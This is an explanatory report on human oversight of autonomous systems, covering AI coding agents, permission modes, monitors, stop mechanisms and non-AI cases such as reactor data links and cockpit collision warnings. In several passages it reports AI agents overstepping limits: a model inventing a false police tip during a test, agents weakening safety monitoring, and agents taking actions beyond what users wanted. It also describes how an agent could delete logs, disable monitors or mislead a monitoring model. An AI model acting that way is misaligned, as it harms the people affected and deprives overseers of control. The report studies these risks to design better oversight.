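- **Relying on tests.** If the code passed, they took it to be correct, which depends on how good the tests are.
- **Skimming.** They looked over summaries, file lists or the names of functions for anything odd.
- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.** One developer released a feature in a programming language that he or she had not known a month earlier.

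The last shortcut provides the least protection where the person is least able to notice a mistake. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes, like the two remote assistants looking at a school bus.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything. They acknowledge that the people they interviewed in July and August 2025 could skip live monitoring because their tasks were small. An agent that runs overnight leaves its user far more to review at the end, and an early mistake can affect hours of later work. Interviews with experienced users also can't measure how many errors those users missed.

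### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested live oversight more directly. The study used 16 websites, each built with one dark pattern, a design that manipulates visitors into doing something they may not want. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and oversaw OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on the other eight. To oversee the agent, they watched recordings. Letting a recording play on counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

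| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Extra item slipped into the shopping cart | 70% | 100% |
| Box already ticked | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

People did better as overseers on ten of the 16 patterns, equally well on four and worse on two. The paper's text describes 14 improvements, which doesn't match its table. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so one person's choice shifts it by about nine points.

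Operator accounts for some of the overseers' success. Tested by itself, it avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. On those 11, overseers avoided the manipulation at least 91% of the time. Nearly all of their failures came on the other five, which are the last five rows of the table. An agent can therefore ask at the right moment and still do the wrong thing because the person approves it.

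People looked at less of the page when they oversaw the agent than when they worked alone. Several examined only the product the agent had chosen and never saw the alternatives. People reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when overseeing, compared with 59% when working alone. Eight described missing actions because they were switching between the agent's written plan and its browser. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had chosen something.

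Overseers often avoided a trap without recognising it, because they stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This is a sensible habit, but they lost nothing by stopping the agent in the experiment. Someone who needs the trash bags the agent is buying has a reason to let it continue.

### Allow, ask and deny

Since nobody can watch every step, users delegate some decisions in advance through three lists. An agent may take actions on the allow list freely, must request approval for those on the ask list, and may never take those on the deny list. Claude Code originally put every file change and command on the ask list. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this meant people couldn't start a large task and walk away.

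Auto mode, which Anthropic began making the default in August 2026, moves most of these decisions to software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the division:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | Allowed without a check |
| Changing files inside the project | Allowed without a check, because users can review the changes in the version history |
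| Running most commands, or using the web and outside services | A second AI model allows or blocks the action |

A later addition denies some actions outright, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside destination. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the system goes back to asking a person about each action.

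How broadly a rule is worded matters as much as whether it is on the allow list or the deny list. "May run the code formatter" permits one harmless job, while "may run any Python program" permits almost anything the computer can do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written their own allow rule for commands, and that many of these rules were broad. Auto mode ignores such broad rules so that they don't switch off its checks. A deny list can be too narrow, because it blocks only what someone thought of in advance.

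Users can also approve a whole plan instead of each action. This requires only one decision, made while the work is still easy to change. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they think harder about plans. However, they may reject many plans as a matter of taste, so the figure doesn't show that they find dangers. A plan can also omit important details. "Remove old test files" may sound fine until the agent lists the files. Users can approve the plan and still have the agent ask before it does anything irreversible or outside the plan.

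### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests to take an action; an earlier figure was 93%. The company thinks many people approve requests without reading them, which is plausible, but the approval rate alone can't prove it. If one request in 200 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects only the dangerous ones approves 99.5% of requests, while someone who never reads them approves 100%. A high approval rate mostly shows that most requests are harmless. It also suggests that Claude Code asks for approval too often, and people tend to miss a rare dangerous request in a long run of harmless ones.

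A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who rejects it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task, and replaced one approval request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command that would never be run. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Just 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

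Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and missed only six that a person caught. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, so a tired person's review would have added almost nothing against this kind of danger.

Anthropic sells the product and published these results to explain a change to it. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Software may also be especially good at catching obvious dangers. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, auto mode missed 17%. It usually identified the action as risky but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. If someone asks an agent to "clean up old branches", only that person knows whether this includes branches that colleagues use.

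Data from real use also favours auto mode, but less conclusively. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users were not assigned to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The results from the planted commands suggest that such reviews work best when they are few and come early in the day's work.

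### Widening permissions with experience

People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

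Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. The data fit that interpretation, but people don't interrupt only to keep a task from failing. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes at the start of 2026, so these figures are weak evidence of how people supervise an agent that runs all night.

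The agent also limits itself by asking questions, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It is unknown whether the agent asked at the right moments.

An agent's record is a better reason to give it more permissions than its user's growing comfort. In *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) propose four stages: the agent advises, then shares the work, then acts alone within limits under human review, and finally works independently under rules that people set. They argue that each reduction in oversight should follow measured improvement. Their framework is conceptual, and they don't specify how much evidence is enough.

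The rule of thumb for sampling closed alerts also gives a rough upper limit on how often an agent causes harm. If an agent has made 300 changes to a database without causing harm, its true rate of harmful changes could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%. That may be acceptable for a test database but not for a payroll database. The record also covers only that kind of change, and much of it has to be rebuilt for each new version of the model.

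### A dashboard for several agents

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a free program from ETH Zürich for following several agents at once. The program draws each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. Opening a desk shows a feed that separates the agent's reasoning from its actions, a timeline of how it spent its time, the commands it ran and a detailed technical log. The user can interrupt the agent with a message, rewrite the task or hand it to a different model.

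Eight people answered questions about two finished runs, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had made. They viewed one run in AgentGUI and the other in the dashboard that came with the agent. With AgentGUI, they took an average of 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93% right instead of 80%. The questions specified what to look for, and nobody had to spot a mistake or follow several live agents, so the study shows only that AgentGUI makes facts quicker to find. As with the Microsoft checklist, people can find things faster without catching more errors.

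AgentGUI also has an automated manager, an AI model that breaks the task into criteria, looks for evidence in the log and files, and sends unfinished work back with comments. In a test with a made-up patient record of 98 files, small models had to produce 15 documents. One round of comments raised completion from 44% to 78% for one model, and from 92% to 98% for the largest. But the scoring only checked that the documents existed. The manager can save a person the work of looking for missing files, but someone still has to check whether the contents are right.

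### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking part in an automated test in which it invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. At 11:27 p.m., it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It made up a tip, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page.

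The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or making any destructive submission, but did not forbid forms in general. A deny list fails when it omits a harmful action, as this one did, and the word "destructive" left Claude to judge what a false tip might do. An allow list that let the model read pages and fill in forms only on practice sites would have prevented the false tip.

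Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police, who had not known about the tip, found it in the website's records, where it was marked as spam and had gone no further, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Anthropic said the incident had minimal real-world impact. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

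The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam, which Anthropic did not control. If it had reached detectives, they could have spent ten weeks pursuing an invented witness before anyone at the company knew about the error. Anthropic also had no reason to fix the instructions during that time. It stopped the test after discovering the tip and added another check for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

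A person reading every step of such a test would probably have missed one form among many random pages. An alert whenever the agent submitted anything to an outside website would have left a much shorter list to read. An operator who saw the tip that night could have called the police the next morning, even without the power to stop the agent.

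## Why let people see a system without letting them command it?

To call the police about the false tip, an operator would have needed only to see what the agent had submitted. Many people need to see a system but have no reason to control it. In the warehouse, a dispatcher wants to know whether the three o'clock truck will be full, a mechanic which robots have weak batteries, and a safety manager how often robots enter aisles where people are working. The argument for giving them a read-only display and nothing more has three premises and a conclusion:

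1. More people need to see a system's state than need to change it.
2. Every extra way to command the system adds chances for mistakes, conflicting orders and attacks.
3. A display adds far fewer of these chances, as long as nobody can send commands through it.
4. Designers should therefore grant access to the system's state widely and command authority narrowly, and use separate mechanisms for the two.

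Each additional person who can command the robots adds risk, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each person accidentally sends a wrong command once in 1,000 working days. Five people would then send one about every 200 working days, and 100 people would send one about every ten. If thieves steal 1% of passwords each year, the chance that they get at least one that can move robots is 5% with five people and 63% with 100. The number of pairs who might give contradictory orders also rises, from ten to 4,950. The calculation overstates the mistakes of people who never use the controls, but a thief could still use their passwords.

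At the Simons Observatory, a group of four telescopes in Chile, any program that can connect to the message server can send commands to any device. This caused no trouble in the laboratories where small teams developed the software. At the full observatory, with more than 250 device programs, Koopman, Bhimani and colleagues (2024), in *The Simons Observatory*, see a risk that several users will send redundant or conflicting commands. No conflicts had yet arisen, because a single operator is responsible for remote observations, a limit kept by custom and not enforced by the software.

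### Least privilege and roles

The argument draws on least privilege, the computer security rule that every user and program should get only the permissions its job requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends the rule mainly because it limits the damage from an accident and leaves investigators with fewer programs to check when someone misuses a permission. The dispatcher's job doesn't involve moving robots, so the dispatcher shouldn't be able to move them.

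Least privilege applies to seeing as well as acting. One of Saltzer and Schroeder's examples is the military rule of "need to know", which restricts who may read a document. The principle therefore supports letting many people see a system's state only if their jobs require it. It is plausible that many people need to know where a truckload of shampoo is, but much less plausible that many need to see a patient's medical record.

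Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended "separation of privilege", which requires two keys for one action, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to trigger it. This is different from separating seeing from acting, despite the similar name. The warehouse could require both the operator and the floor supervisor to approve a robot's entry into an aisle where someone is working. A thief with only the operator's password then couldn't send the robot in.

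Companies usually apply least privilege through role-based access control, which attaches permissions to jobs instead of individuals. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) gives the example of a hospital where doctors can read and change a file of prescriptions but pharmacists can only read it. An administrator assigns people to roles, and those people can't pass their permissions on to colleagues. When a dispatcher leaves, the administrator removes them from the role and adds their successor, without reconsidering each permission.

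Some jobs need finer permissions than read and write. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's bank example, a teller and an accounting supervisor need to read and change the same files, but the teller records deposits while the supervisor corrects errors. The bank therefore authorizes each role to perform specific transactions. Similarly, the warehouse can let a role reroute robots without letting it change their speed limits.

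### From hidden buttons to one-way links

Designers can keep commands out of a display in several ways. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Mechanism | What it prevents | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden or locked buttons | Accidental clicks | Commands sent without using the screen |
| Read-only role, enforced by the server | Commands from that user's account | Commands from a stolen account with more permissions, or through a flaw in the server |
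| Separate network | Commands sent directly from viewers' computers | Commands through any device connected to both networks |
| One-way data link | Any message sent back over the link | Commands by another route, including a phone call to the operator |

If the "stop" button is only hidden on the dispatcher's screen, the server still accepts the command from anyone who writes a short program to send it. One control panel at the Simons Observatory has a lock that users open by clicking on it, and they can then start or stop any device program listed there. The observatory was also planning access levels with different credentials, which Koopman and colleagues describe as protection against accidents, not malice. This is a reasonable aim for scientists who trust one another, but Saltzer and Schroeder warn that preventing mistakes isn't enough to make a system secure.

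When the server enforces roles, it checks every request and refuses anything the user's role doesn't allow. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend refusing by default because the resulting errors are easier to find. If an administrator forgets to give the dispatcher access to the map, the dispatcher will soon complain. If the administrator forgets to put a command on a deny list, nobody may notice until someone uses it.

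Viewers can see a copy of the data on a separate network whose computers have no direct connection to the robots. An attacker who takes over the display server still can't command a robot from there. The weak points are the equipment that copies the data across and any laptop, login system or maintenance connection that joins the two networks.

A one-way data link, or data diode, makes a return message physically impossible. A common design uses an optical fibre with a light source at the system's end and only a light detector at the viewers' end. A software flaw can't turn the detector into a light source. However, the receiving computer can't confirm that a reading arrived or ask for it again, so the sender has to number its messages and repeat them, and the display has to show any gaps. Engineers also can't use the link to repair a fault remotely.

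### What "read-only" leaves open

Saltzer and Schroeder divide security violations into releasing information, changing it, and preventing others from using it. A read-only restriction guards only against changes to the resources it covers.

Suppose an AI agent has read-only access to a customer database, but also has a terminal and an email account. With that database access it can't change a customer's record, but it can email the whole customer list to a stranger or run so many searches that the staff can't use the database. If it finds an administrator's password in a file, it can log in as the administrator and change any record. Because "read-only" describes only the database permission, an accurate description of the agent would list everything it can reach and what it can do with each item.

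The power to change permissions also matters. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user named O'Hara could gain access to a file. Checking O'Hara's current permissions isn't enough, because O'Hara may be able to change them, or to change who is allowed to change them. Similarly, a dispatcher who can edit the list of roles could give themselves a role that commands the robots.

Information can also work like a command if the system acts on it. Waymo's remote assistants can't steer or brake, but one assistant's answer of "No" led a car to drive past a school bus.

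### A regulator's view of a reactor

During the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC received plant data by voice. According to its 2022 guide, *Emergency Response Data System*, relaying routine readings this way took too long and introduced too many errors. Experts spent valuable time on the calls, and an incorrect reading could distract them from the real problems for long periods.

The NRC therefore had to decide its role in an accident and what it needed to see. Its main job would be to monitor the company running the plant and make sure the company gave sound advice on protecting people outside. This required data on the reactor core and its coolant, the containment building, the release of radioactivity, and the weather, which affects where the radioactivity goes. The NRC built the Emergency Response Data System in the early 1990s to collect these readings directly from the plants' computers.

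The company must open the link within an hour of declaring an emergency at the NRC's "Alert" level or higher. The plant's computer then sends readings every 15 seconds, each labelled with its quality. The NRC cannot open the link itself. If the plant's sending computer could communicate with a safety system, the company must put isolation devices between them, as it must for the read-only safety display in the control room.

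The link is two-way. The NRC's computer sends back short messages such as "accepted", "initiate" and "terminate", which control the flow of data. None of these messages operates the reactor, but because a return path exists, the separation depends on software and isolation devices.

States within ten miles of a plant can also see the data if they sign an agreement with the NRC, partly so that a state and the NRC don't work with different numbers. Each state's users can see only the data for their own emergency zone, and the system disables accounts after 90 days without use.

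The main weakness of this arrangement is that the regulator depends on the plant for its data. The one-hour limit starts when the company declares an emergency, so a crew that misunderstands an accident also delays the NRC's data. At Three Mile Island, the crew took more than two hours to close off the leaking valve. The company also doesn't have to send readings from before it opened the link. The NRC encourages plants to transmit continuously, which would remove the delay, but the regulator and the crew would still rely on the same sensors. The phone line still carries information that the readings don't include, such as the crew's actions and recommendations.

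The NRC reports that more reliable data improved its ability to inform others in an emergency. The guide includes no measurements of that improvement, so it is stronger evidence that separating seeing from acting is workable than that doing so makes people safer.

### Should controllers see a cockpit's collision warning?

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and, if a collision is likely, instructs the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. *TCAS RA Display to Controllers* (2017), a study by Belgium's air traffic control company, Belgocontrol, explains that this instruction normally comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. The instruction takes precedence over the controller's, and the controller should not interfere.

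Controllers usually learn about the instruction only if a pilot reports it by radio. Pilots report 48% of instructions to climb or descend, according to SKYbrary's *RA Downlink*, an article in an online aviation safety reference. A controller who doesn't know about the instruction may tell the pilots to do the opposite. Such contradictory instructions contributed to the 2002 collision between a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 over Lake Constance, as Kaminski-Morrow reported for FlightGlobal. Investigators recommended developing a way to send the cockpit's instruction to air traffic control automatically.

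Such a display would help controllers know when not to act, but they would still have their radios, so only a rule would stop them from interfering. The NRC's separation is different because the people watching have no controls at all.

EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across much of Europe, studied the idea from 2003 to 2007. Using a mathematical model, it estimated that a controller handling cruising aircraft learns of an instruction an average of 30 seconds after the pilots do. That is often too late, since the aircraft may already have passed each other. With an automatic display, the controller would know within nine seconds in 95% of cases, according to the *FARADS (Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study) Close-out Report* (2007).

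The studies with controllers were less conclusive. In the first, in November 2003, 30 controllers watched the display and most saw clear benefits, according to EUROCONTROL's *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (2009). But they were watching replays, so they couldn't give any instructions.

EUROCONTROL's *RADE-2A Experimental Report* (2007) describes a better test, in which 12 controllers managed live simulated traffic in 48 runs, half of them with the display. Controllers gave two instructions that contradicted those in the cockpit, both in runs without the display. This is encouraging, but if the display had no effect, both errors would still occur in runs without it about a quarter of the time. Aircraft came closer together than the rules allow just as often with the display as without it.

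The display did improve controllers' memory of events caused by a pilot's or controller's error, but it made no difference when the warning arose only because an aircraft was climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude.

EUROCONTROL's two reports from May 2007 disagree about whether the display drew controllers' attention away from other aircraft. The simulation report found no sign that it did, because controllers responded to unrelated requests from pilots equally well in both conditions. The close-out report says that controllers may have understood the emergency better at the expense of other traffic. An experiment with 12 people can't rule out a modest effect.

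Later simulations in Langen, Germany, confirmed that the display was feasible but couldn't reproduce authentic cockpit instructions, so the researchers collected no quantitative results, according to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink on the controller working position*.

The pilots' federation IFALPA asked for the display in a 2003 paper for a conference of ICAO, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards. The controllers' federation IFATCA opposes it. Duncan Auld, a Sydney controller and IFATCA officer, explains its reasons in *Why TCAS Downlinking Is a Bad Idea* (2015). He points out that a controller learns from a pilot's radio report that the cockpit has received an instruction, that the crew is following it, and that the aircraft is leaving its assigned path. The display can show only that there is an instruction, and false signals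 make even that uncertain.

A controller remains responsible for keeping aircraft apart until the pilot reports the instruction. A controller who sees the instruction on the screen may assume that the crew is following it and stop trying to separate the aircraft, when the crew is doing nothing. EUROCONTROL recognised the same danger but attributed it to the combination of the display and the existing rules.

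Auld also argues that telling more people about a last-chance warning creates more opportunities for confusion. About two-thirds of these warnings in busy European and North American airspace involve aircraft that are about to level off. Such warnings usually require no change from the assigned path, so the display would show controllers many warnings they can't usefully act on. Auld would rather have autopilots follow the cockpit's instruction automatically and slow an aircraft's climb or descent before it levels off, which prevents many of the warnings.

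According to SKYbrary, some air traffic providers had adopted the display by April 2015, while Britain's regulator had asked its provider not to use it. There was no international procedure for using it.

The display very probably informs controllers sooner, but there is little evidence that it prevents accidents. It can partly meet Auld's objection about responsibility by presenting the cockpit's instruction as what the aircraft has been told to do and showing the aircraft's measured climb or descent beside it. If the instruction is "climb" and the aircraft is still descending, the controller can see the mismatch. But radar data may be several seconds old, and the controller still needs a rule for what to do next.

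### Protecting the monitor

An autonomous system must not be able to change its own monitor. An AI agent that can edit any file on its computer may also be able to delete its log, raise the threshold for an alert or switch off the monitoring program. It could do this without trying to hide anything, for example by deleting old logs to free up disk space. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which AI agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News.

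The agent's records should go directly to another computer that accepts new entries but won't let the agent change or delete old ones. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of relying on stored records to reveal a break-in, because a clever attacker can erase the evidence along with the damage. Keeping the records on a separate computer makes the evidence harder to erase. That computer should also raise an alert if records stop arriving, because otherwise a disabled monitor can look the same as an inactive agent.

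A one-way link from the agent to the monitor stops people on the monitoring side from commanding the agent, but the agent could still send the monitor false records or, if the monitor is a language model, text that misleads it. Some of the evidence should therefore come from a source the agent doesn't control. In Philadelphia, for example, the police website kept its own record of the false tip.

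If the monitor can stop the agent, an attacker who takes over the monitor can stop it too. The monitor therefore needs at least as much protection as the operator's controls.

### Time, skill and motivation

People who can see a problem but not fix it lose time contacting someone who can. Suppose a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second is heading for a person kneeling 30 metres away, and will reach them in 20 seconds. A viewer with a stop button might need five seconds to react, while a phone call to the operator might take 40. If the problem is a battery that will run out in an hour, a phone call is fast enough.

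Separating seeing from acting is therefore safe only when people can notice a problem, pass it on and respond faster than it develops. For faster problems, the warehouse needs an automatic stop or a stop button for the person watching. The button would give that person limited command authority, without letting them reroute a robot or change its speed limit. The law may also require that someone be able to intervene.

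Skill is harder to preserve. Bainbridge argued that operators who rarely take control lose the ability to do it well, and people without controls get no practice. They may also find it harder to judge which problems matter, because they never see how the system responds to a command. The warehouse could rotate viewers through the operator's desk or train them on a simulator. Both take staff time, and rotation gives more people temporary command authority.

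The evidence on motivation is indirect. In the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, people who oversaw an AI wanted to make a meaningful contribution, but the study didn't compare people with and without the power to act. A sensible precaution is to tell viewers what happened after each problem they reported, because a mechanic who never learns whether anyone replaced a faulty battery has little reason to report the next one.

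### Can watching prevent anything?

Critics of monitoring can point out that a display doesn't stop a robot. Computer scientists have made this limit precise for programs that monitor other programs. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, divide a program's actions into four types:

| Type of action | Can the monitor block it? | Can the monitor add it? |
|---|---|---|
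| Observable | No | No |
| Suppressible | Yes | No |
| Insertable | No | Yes |
| Controllable | Yes | Yes |

Sending an email is their example of a suppressible action, because the monitor can prevent the email but can't write one for the program. An extra delay before the program handles a request is insertable, because the monitor can add a delay but can't remove one the program makes itself.

Khoury and Hallé build on earlier work by Schneider, who studied monitors whose only power is to halt a program. If such a monitor can block every action, it can enforce exactly the rules that forbid some irreparable "bad thing". The monitor has to halt the program earlier if the bad thing is an action it can only observe. For example, software can't stop a falling carton, so it has to block the turn that would make a robot hit the shelf and knock the carton off.

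Someone with a read-only display can only observe actions. They may detect every broken rule but can't enforce any, so prevention depends on someone else. If a viewer notices 90% of problems, 90% of the messages get through and the recipient acts in time on 80% of those, this prevents about 65% of the harm. A perfect display would raise this only to 72%. Before the Toledo refinery fire, communication failed because nobody sent an email. The warehouse therefore has to keep someone with command authority on duty and make sure that viewers can reach them, which costs money even on quiet days.

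Watching a system can also prevent harm by changing what people do elsewhere. The NRC can improve the advice about evacuating a town without operating the reactor, and an air traffic controller who sees the instruction displayed in a cockpit can help by not issuing another.

### Leaks and interference

Wide access to a system's state can reveal more than designers intend. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975 that a warehouse's inventory reports might show how well its manager was doing the job, and suggested limiting the reports to people with a legitimate reason to judge the manager's performance. They also described an airline that didn't let its reservation agents print passenger lists, so that the right level of management would review any police request for one. A live map of sixty robots could reveal how fast each worker packs, or show a thief where the most expensive goods are even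 if the thief can't control the robots.

The warehouse can reduce this risk by limiting what people in each role can see. The dispatcher might see the progress of each truck but not the names of the packers, and a supplier might see yesterday's figures instead of today's. The NRC similarly limits what each state can see. But a person who sees only one part of the system may miss a problem that spans several parts. If three suppliers each see one burst carton, none of them will notice that the same robot dropped all three.

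Viewers can also interfere by distracting the operator. If 20 people each make a one-minute call every ten minutes, the calls add up to 20 minutes in every ten, twice the time the operator has. During an emergency, one named person should collect their questions and pass on only those the operator needs to handle.

People often phone because they can't see the answer, so a good display may reduce these calls. The NRC built its data link partly because asking for readings by voice took up so much of its experts' time. If the warehouse's dispatcher can see that 38 of the 40 items for the three o'clock truck will arrive on time, he or she has less reason to phone the operator at ten to three.

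## Who should be able to stop the system?

A dispatcher with a read-only display may see a robot driving towards someone and have no way to stop it. Another person, or an automatic device, has to be able to intervene before the robot reaches them. Besides providing a stop button, the warehouse has to decide in advance how that intervention will work.

| Part of the arrangement | The warehouse's choice |
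|---|---|
| A path independent of the system | Wall buttons and a separate radio channel that act directly on each robot's brakes |
| A defined safe state | The robot brakes, lowers its shelf and stays where it is |
| Named holders | The operator, the floor supervisor and anyone within reach of a wall button |
| A time budget | 15 seconds from the start of a problem to a standstill |
| Emergency access | A sealed code that lets a shift leader stop the fleet and records who used it |
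| A rule for restarting | Two people must agree that the cause is gone |

### A stop that works when the software doesn't

If the stop button on the operator's screen sends its command through the fleet software, it will fail when that software freezes, which is one of the times the operator most needs it. The stop therefore needs its own wiring or radio channel and must work without the normal display. Because radio can also fail, each robot can be set to receive a "carry on" signal every half second and brake if it misses two in a row. The robots will then stop if the transmitter breaks, but brief interference will also stop them. The operator also needs evidence from a camera or the robots' wheels that they have stopped, because a light that only confirms the command can mislead. At Three Mile Island, a light indicated that a valve had been commanded to close when the valve was actually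 stuck open.

Typing "stop" into an AI agent's chat works only if the agent complies, and closing the window may leave programs the agent started still running. A more dependable method is to use an account the agent can't access to cancel its passwords, cut its network connection and end everything it started.

Microsoft has proposed training models to accept being stopped, and building a mechanism that can stop them if they don't. In September 2026, it published a draft code of conduct for its own models. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that the code requires models to respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and to stop working when their authorisation expires. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail a task if it can't finish it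 without breaking the code. Microsoft had not yet trained any models on the draft, and expected a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote on 10 October 2026 that companies should treat a model as compromised from the start and always give an authorised person a way to halt it, even mid-task, as Mijares Torres reported in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI* (2026). This emergency brake should not depend on the model recognising its own mistake, according to Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls*. A model should also not be able to grant itself permissions or override its safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026).

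Microsoft sells AI infrastructure to companies, so it could profit from demand for such controls. But the two proposals complement each other, because a model that accepts a stop can finish writing a record before it halts, while the brake covers cases where it doesn't accept one.

### From alert to effect

A time budget adds up how long each step takes, from the start of a problem to the moment the machine is safe. The figures below are invented and given in seconds.

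| Step | Automatic stop | Operator with a stop button | Read-only viewer who phones the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the problem | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Someone notices the alert | – | 4 | 4 |
| That person works out what it means | – | 8 | 8 |
| The operator answers the phone | – | – | 25 |
| The operator listens and decides | – | – | 6 |
| The operator presses the button | – | 1 | 1 |
| The robot comes to a standstill | 1 | 1 | 1 |
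| **Total** | **2** | **15** | **46** |

If a robot will hit someone in four seconds, only the automatic stop is fast enough. If the robot will reach a flooded aisle in 30 seconds, the operator also has time to stop it, but a phone call would take too long. If a battery will overheat in five minutes, the automatic stop, the operator, and a phone call are all fast enough.

The operator can respond in 15 seconds only when free. If each alert takes a minute to settle, a new one that arrives while the operator is busy waits 30 seconds on average. The total is 45 seconds, too long for the flooded aisle. The warehouse should measure the time budget on busy shifts and plan for slow responses, such as the slowest one in twenty. An alert that may require a stop should also interrupt the operator instead of waiting in the list.

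Designers can sometimes give the operator more time instead. A robot six metres from a person reaches them in four seconds at 1.5 metres a second, but in 20 seconds at 0.3. The operator could stop the slower robot, though few warehouses would accept that speed everywhere. Delays are less of a problem for some AI agents. Holding an agent's outgoing emails for two minutes gives someone time to cancel a bad one.

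An agent's damage may also build up gradually. An agent that wrongly deletes 50 records a second will delete 750 in 15 seconds and 2,300 in 46. An automatic limit of 100 deletions without approval caps the loss no matter how slowly people respond.

False alarms also trigger automatic stops. The monitoring program described earlier raised about 110 alerts a day, of which about 100 were false. If each alert stopped the whole fleet for five minutes, the warehouse would stand still for more than nine hours a day. If each stopped only one of the sixty robots for that long, the fleet would lose about 0.6% of its working time. It makes sense to keep automatic stops as local as the danger allows and leave most decisions about stopping the fleet to people.

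### When stopping is dangerous

The reactor at Three Mile Island shut down within seconds, but its fuel still overheated, because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends. A shutdown is safe only if the cooling continues. An aircraft in flight can't stop at all, and a robotaxi that stops in the road can block an ambulance, as happened in San Francisco. Designers therefore have to define a safe state that the system can reach from wherever it is.

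Engineers distinguish between stopping a machine by cutting its power immediately and using the power to brake it before cutting it off. The choice matters because a robot arm that suddenly loses power may drop what it is holding.

If someone cuts off an AI agent halfway through moving 600 employees' payroll records to a new database, some records could end up in both databases or in neither. Letting the agent finish the current record and then hold is usually safer. But if the agent is corrupting every record it touches, an immediate cut-off is better. The operator needs both controls, and instructions on when to use each.

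One of the scenarios Microsoft published with its code checks whether a model stops a file transfer without also deciding on its own to reverse the completed steps, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Reversing those steps may seem tidy, but it is a new action that nobody approved, and it could destroy the only remaining copies. The published examples are synthetic conversations, so they are weak evidence of what a model would do with real files.

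### One person to stop, two to restart

It makes sense to let one person stop the robots but require two to restart them, because a mistaken restart can bring back the danger, while a mistaken stop usually wastes time.

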